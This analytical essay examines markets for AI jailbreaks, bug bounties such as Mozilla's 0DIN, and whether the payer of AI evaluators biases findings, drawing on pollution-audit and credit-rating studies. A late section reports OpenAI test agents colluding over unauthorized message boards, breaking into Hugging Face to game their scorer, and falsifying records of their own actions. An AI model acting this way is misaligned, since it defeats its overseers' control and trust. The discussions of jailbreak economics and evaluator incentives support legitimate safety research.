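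The lack of offers for Fable 5 is weak evidence about demand. Anthropic shut off the model three days after its release, and ZeroFox stopped collecting evidence four days later, so a seller had little time to find a customer and soon had nothing to sell. The free release of the method is better evidence, since someone who expected a large payment would probably have kept it secret.

Whether criminals outbid developers therefore depends on the type of flaw. OpenAI and Google exclude ordinary jailbreaks from their public AI bounties, so a criminal who pays $50 for one outbids them. OpenAI offers up to $50,000 for universal biology jailbreaks, and none of these observers reports a competing buyer. The cybersecurity jailbreaks that criminals want most fall between these two cases because Anthropic invites reports of them for Fable 5 but has announced no reward.

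### Why a jailbreak is cheap

A jailbreak would sell for less than a complete phone exploit, if only because it is less useful to the buyer. The exploit provides a particular person's messages and location, while a jailbreak makes an AI assistant more cooperative, which may not help the buyer commit a crime. Several features of AI models lower the price of jailbreaks further.

A buyer won't pay more for a jailbreak than it would cost to find another. FAR.AI estimated that cost at $24 for a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 limited to cyberattacks, which leaves a seller little room for profit. A buyer also won't pay for abilities available for free in an open-weight model, which anyone can download and permanently strip of its safeguards. So a jailbreak is worth at most the extra benefit of using the guarded model instead.

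The developer of a closed model can also end that benefit for everyone at once by changing the safeguards. Suppose a jailbreak earns its buyer an extra $1,000 a week and has a 50% chance each week of being blocked. It will last two weeks on average and be worth $2,000. A method that earned the same amount each week for a year would be worth $52,000.

Every prompt passes through the developer's servers, so each use of a jailbreak raises the chance that the developer will notice and block it. If each user adds, for example, a 5% chance a week of that happening, a buyer has reason to pay more for exclusive access, but a seller would find exclusivity hard to promise.

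| Buyers | Average life | Worth to each buyer | Worth to all buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 weeks | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 10 | 2.5 weeks | $2,500 | $25,000 |

A seller who got $20,000 for exclusive rights to a jailbreak could secretly sell the same prompt to nine other people for about $22,000 more. The first buyer can foresee this and may refuse to pay much more than $2,500. Weekly payments that end when the jailbreak stops working would make the seller more careful, but criminals can't sue each other for breach of contract. A subscription service partly solves the problem by hiding the prompt from customers, which may be one reason services are easier to find than exclusive jailbreaks.

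Subscription prices don't show how much an operator would pay for a new jailbreak. A service that charges 100 customers €100 a month takes in €10,000 a month. If a jailbreak kept the service running for three months, it could be worth up to €30,000 to the operator, less other costs. That is close to the top rewards developers offer for biology. But this estimate assumes that the operator has no free alternative, and most seem to have several.

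### When the price could rise

Buyers would pay more for a jailbreak if only one model had a valuable ability and its safeguards blocked that ability well. They couldn't use an open-weight model instead, and they couldn't expect to find another jailbreak cheaply. By FAR.AI's method, finding a universal jailbreak would cost more than $14,000 for the best-protected models, compared with $58 for Grok 4.5 across all the subjects tested.

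Software exploits are the most obvious example, because they already have buyers. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) reports that the security company XBOW took six days to build an attack on Chrome, worth $250,000 according to the article's headline. The attack combined three flaws, which Google has since fixed. XBOW used a public model, but if only a guarded model could do such work, a jailbreak of that model might be worth much of what the resulting exploits would sell for. In the earlier example, raising the benefit from $1,000 to $50,000 a week would make an exclusive jailbreak worth $1 million, the price Crowdfense advertises for a complete attack on Windows.

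The price of a bypass would fall once another developer released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic said less capable models could match what Amazon's bypass got from Fable 5. If so, a criminal had little reason to pay for that bypass. A criminal could also look for a stolen account from an organization with access to the less restricted Mythos 5. Governments might have cheaper options too, such as training their own models or getting approved access to one without safeguards.

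Prompt injections could also become expensive because, like phone exploits, they can give an attacker access to a victim's data and accounts. An attacker who hijacks a company's AI agent may be able to read the company's email or move its money, and no open-weight model offers the same access. The developer can still block the attack centrally, but it could be valuable even so, because a thief may need it to work only once.

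Developers don't necessarily have to match the highest bid. Selling to criminals is illegal and unreliable, while reporting a flaw brings legal income and sometimes public credit, so many finders would accept less money to report it. But a reward of zero gives the finder no legal income, and it may be the easiest to improve on.

### When a middleman sells flaws to subscribers

Some intermediaries buy flaws to protect people, but they need income too. Kannan and Telang (2005), in *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?*, found that a company that pays finders and sells early warnings to subscribers can leave users worse off than a public body that relies on unpaid reports and warns everyone.

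In their model, one finder and one attacker race to discover a single flaw. The company first sets the finder's reward and the subscription fee. The finder and the attacker then decide how hard to search, and users decide whether to subscribe. Each user has a number θ, spread evenly between zero and a maximum t, and would lose θ² in an attack. If subscribing prevents an attack with probability K, a user subscribes when θ²K is greater than the fee. The company earns the most by charging

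4Kt²/9,

which only users with θ above 2t/3 will pay. Whatever the value of K, two thirds of users remain outside the service.

The reward helps by making the finder search harder, which leads the attacker to search less because he is less likely to find the flaw first. But the company can earn more by leaking the flaw to the public once its subscribers are safe. Without a leak, a subscription helps only if the attacker would later have found the flaw himself, whereas a leak endangers everyone who hasn't subscribed as soon as the finder reports the flaw. Leaking therefore raises K, which raises the fee.

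The table applies their formulas with the values they use for their graphs, assuming that nobody finds the flaw without being paid or making an effort. Costs are per $100 that the average user could lose in an attack, and they include subscription fees or the taxes that pay for rewards.

| Arrangement | Chance that the attacker finds the flaw first | Expected cost to users |
|---|---|---|
| Public body that pays nothing | 42% | $42 |
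| Company that leaks | 22% | $57 |
| Company that doesn't leak | 37% | $39 |
| Public body that pays finders | 25% | $32 |

The leaking company halves the attacker's chance of finding the flaw first, yet users are worse off than if nobody were paid to search. It can charge about 21 times as much as the company that doesn't leak. In this example, banning leaks makes the company better for users than a public body that shares volunteers' reports free with everyone. But the volunteer system is better once the finder and the attacker each have more than about a 12% chance of discovering the flaw without effort. A public body that pays finders is best for users because it encourages searching and leaves nobody out.

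Kannan and Telang assume a monopoly that deals with only one flaw, so it has no reputation to protect. A real company caught leaking would probably lose its finders and its customers. Kannan and Telang also didn't test their model on data. Their more lasting point is that an intermediary can profit from other people's danger, even when its payments lead to more discoveries.

### Mozilla's 0DIN

0DIN, owned by Firefox maker Mozilla, is an intermediary of this kind for AI flaws. Under terms updated on October 2, 2026, it pays $500 to $15,000 for flaws in widely used models and AI applications, whoever developed them. It rates jailbreaks from low to high severity and pays up to $5,000 for them, including many that developers' own bounties exclude. However, OpenAI's top biology reward is more than three times 0DIN's maximum.

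0DIN partly solves Arrow's problem of selling a secret. A finder can first send a short summary that names the model and describes the flaw in general terms. 0DIN replies within three business days, saying whether the flaw qualifies and roughly what it would pay. The finder can wait for that reply before deciding whether to reveal the details, though 0DIN still sets the final amount at its discretion.

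0DIN sells its findings by subscription. According to 0DIN, the free plan includes summary information and some ready-made tests, while the prompts, the models' responses and bulk downloads require a paid plan. It gives subscription details on request and has not published its revenue from the service, so outsiders can't tell whether subscribers cover the cost of the bounties or Mozilla subsidizes them.

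0DIN's rules remove much of the danger in Kannan and Telang's model. 0DIN tries to contact the affected developer after agreeing terms with the finder, and the developer can ask for the full report. If the developer then repairs a closed model, the repair protects every user, including those who don't subscribe to 0DIN. For flaws in models, 0DIN publishes the details only once it decides that the flaw no longer matters much for mainstream models. If it follows that rule, it can't frighten people into subscribing by leaking a jailbreak that still works.

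But the rule sets no deadline for flaws in models, and 0DIN alone decides when a flaw has been dealt with. If a developer ignores a report, or no good repair exists, the details could stay unpublished indefinitely. For flaws in applications, 0DIN gives a developer it has reached at most 120 days before publishing. Long secrecy would also benefit a subscription business if paying customers could see the details in the meantime. 0DIN describes its feed as containing disclosed findings, but it also labels each report with its publication status, so it isn't clear how much subscribers see before everyone else.

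0DIN also gives some of its work away. Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* announced a free scanner with 179 tests from the community and six from the bounty program. 0DIN's *Product Updates* lists a public collection of past disclosures, released in May 2026. These releases help small companies that would never buy a subscription, particularly those running open-weight models that no developer can repair for them. Those companies would benefit more if a government or an industry fund paid 0DIN to give every affected company the same warnings as its subscribers, at the same time.

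## Does it matter who pays the evaluator?

Evaluators can get their money from the developers they test, or from subscribers, donors or taxpayers. People who don't want developers to choose their own inspectors expect the source of the money to affect the findings. The best evidence for this comes from other industries, and the strongest study is a randomized trial of pollution auditors in India.

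### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more heavily polluting factories to undergo a yearly environmental audit. A private auditor visits three times, measures pollution in the plant's air and wastewater, and reports to the state regulator. An auditor can't serve the same plant for more than three years in a row and can lose its certification for a false report, but the plant chooses and pays the auditor. When the trial began, plants typically paid about 24,000 rupees ($480), although a proper audit of a textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

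Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial covering 473 plants. They left 240 under the old system and randomly assigned the other 233 to a new one, which differed in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
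3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These repeat measurements were called back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the back-checks earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also back-checked some plants under the old system. The results for airborne particles were especially striking.

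| Readings under the old system | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Just within it, at 75% to 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from better auditors joining the new system.

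About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the difference fell to 0.11 standard deviations and was only borderline significant.

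Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Accurate reports probably changed the behavior of these plants most because they faced the harshest penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was just above the limit.

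We can't tell from the trial how much the source of payment mattered, because the researchers introduced the changes as a package. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If a central pool paid the auditors but plants still chose them, plants could keep choosing lenient ones. Without back-checks, auditors could take the higher fee and still report inaccurately. There is weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped, since auditors in the new system began reporting noticeably more pollution when the bonus started. The researchers tentatively put the extra cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300.

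### Credit ratings before and after issuers paid

The history of credit ratings offers a test of this question, because the main thing that changed was who paid. Rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its bonds. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its ratings until July 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same switch four years earlier.

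*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general change in bond risk over those years would have affected both agencies' ratings, so it would not explain why the difference disappeared.

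S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. The increase lowered a bond's interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point, saving the issuer an average of $51,000 a year. Ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

S&P didn't switch to charging issuers at random, and something else about the company may have changed in 1974. The higher ratings weren't necessarily less accurate, since S&P may have been too harsh when investors paid. But a general correction wouldn't obviously be limited to the issuers with the strongest reasons to want higher ratings, so the conflict of interest is the more convincing explanation.

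Having investors pay doesn't guarantee honest ratings either. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Regulations make it costly for some investors to hold bonds with low ratings, so an investor who wants a risky, high-yield bond benefits from a generous rating. Similarly, a bank that has already built its customer service on an AI model might prefer a reassuring evaluation, even when the bank is paying for it.

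### What carries over to AI

The conflict of interest carries over most directly to AI, because a developer, like the plants in Gujarat, can usually choose its evaluator and decide whether to hire it again. But an evaluator with a public reputation to protect also has a reason to be accurate.

Back-checks are harder to copy. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same place with the same equipment, usually within a couple of weeks. A second AI evaluator can rerun a known jailbreak or a standard benchmark almost as easily. But if one team looks for misalignment for three days and finds nothing, and another finds a serious problem after three weeks, the first team may have been honest and competent but short of time. The two might also disagree about whether the same transcript shows deception or confusion.

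An AI evaluator can therefore please a developer without lying, by choosing easier tests, stopping early, or describing a worrying result as inconclusive. The Gujarat auditors, by contrast, had to write down false numbers, which a back-check could expose.

Random assignment would also be less practical for frontier AI than it was in Gujarat, where 34 to 42 audit firms worked in each year of the trial. Few organizations can test frontier models, and they need time to learn each developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about a client is expensive. Longer assignments would suit AI, but they would also give evaluators and developers more time to become friendly.

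Finally, the plants responded because a regulator could shut them down. A more honest evaluation of an AI model may change little unless someone with authority over the developer acts on it.

### What government testers found

Outside testers have found flaws that developers missed, as Amazon did with Fable 5. The best earlier example comes from the British and American government institutes, which tested several versions of the filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release.

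Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what the two government testers found. Some attacks got around early filters completely, and Anthropic patched the flaws they exploited. One universal jailbreak disguised harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of blocking that one method. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

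Governments ran these tests, but Anthropic's cooperation made them much more productive. Anthropic gave the testers unreleased safeguards, unprotected versions of the models, details of how the filters worked and a list of known weaknesses. The testers could also see the filters' scores during testing, so they could tell whether an attack was getting closer to success. A contractor working for Anthropic with the same access and skill might have found the same flaws.

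Cases like these are also a biased sample. Developers decide which findings to publish, and they have more reason to describe a flaw they have fixed than one they haven't. To judge whether government testers do better than paid contractors, we would need to know how often each searched and found nothing.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyze the incident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

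Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. That is nearly 5% of METR's 2024 spending. OpenAI also provided about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, a copy of the message board the agents had used, and staff to answer questions.

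OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but the investigators found that roughly 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. The agents attacked mainly to learn how the program that scored their work operated, so that they could trick it. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified the record of its own actions, though every case the investigators saw was a small test.

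The investigators also found that their first data were incomplete. During the second visit, they tried to trace 15 messages about the attack to the agents that wrote them, but could match only three to the roughly 285 transcripts OpenAI had selected. OpenAI later traced six with a more detailed search. It then repeated the check with about 300 messages, estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity, and invited the investigators back to study a much fuller set. The investigators believe the final data covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

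But OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions that left out much of what an outsider might want to know:

- **Other periods.** The investigation covered June 26 to July 13, and almost all the data came from July 7 onward. Agents had used unauthorized message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after July 13. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they eventually gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure.
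- **Causes and remedies.** The investigators did not examine how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate.
- **The main model.** About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had since shut down, so the investigators couldn't run new tests on it.
- **The analysis itself.** There was far too much material for three people to read. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. It sometimes described the agents' behavior too charitably, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

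OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators say that, except where the report notes otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also say that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, although they stand by their findings. An evaluator that takes no money can still have a reason to keep a developer happy, because it needs the developer's permission for its next investigation.

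Some readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong criticized these terms. One argued that the report couldn't be called independent, since OpenAI could edit it and refuse access next time. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice when the original arrangement proved inadequate. Both points are fair, because the investigators got far more evidence than an outsider normally would, but only OpenAI could decide to give it to them.

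The incident doesn't allow a comparison with paid work either. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company also engaged the security firm CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate key findings and suggest improvements. Their job was different from METR's and Redwood's, so differences between the groups' findings would tell us little about the effect of payment.

### The trial that would answer the question

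No one appears to have published a controlled comparison of different ways of paying AI evaluators. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay. A trial could show which alternatives work.

Such a trial could improve on the one in Gujarat by varying who chooses the evaluator separately from who pays. Researchers would randomly assign each test to one of four arrangements, keeping the fee, time and access the same in all four.

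| | Developer pays | Common fund pays |
|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses the evaluator | The usual commercial arrangement | Changes only the payer |
| Lottery chooses the evaluator | Changes only who chooses | Closest to the Gujarat trial |

An independent laboratory could replace the back-checks by training known flaws into copies of some models and keeping the list secret from developers and evaluators. One copy might help with a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, and another might cheat only under certain conditions. The researchers would count how many planted flaws each evaluator found and how many false alarms it raised. Independent judges who didn't know the payment arrangement could assess whether each report understated how serious the flaws were.

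The trial would have to run for several rounds, because evaluators might be lenient in the hope of being rehired. Developers who choose their own evaluators would decide whom to rehire after reading the reports but before learning which flaws were planted. Each evaluator should also work under more than one arrangement, as some auditors did in Gujarat, so that differences in skill aren't mistaken for effects of payment. The researchers could use the checklist in *Audit Cards* (2025) to record what access and time each evaluator had, and its other ties to the developer.

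If evaluators found 50% of planted flaws when the developer paid and 70% when a fund paid, researchers would need about 180 tests in all, each with one planted flaw, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At an assumed $20,000 per test, that would cost about $3.6 million. Detecting a difference of ten percentage points would take about 770 tests and cost more than $15 million. The same tests could also measure the effect of who chooses the evaluator, provided that the effect of who pays doesn't depend heavily on who chooses.

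The researchers could run that many tests only because they used small models and short investigations. The results might not apply to an evaluator that spends months inside a frontier developer and depends on it for access. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. A second trial could vary access instead, by guaranteeing some evaluators a return visit whatever they report and letting the developer decide whether to invite the others back.
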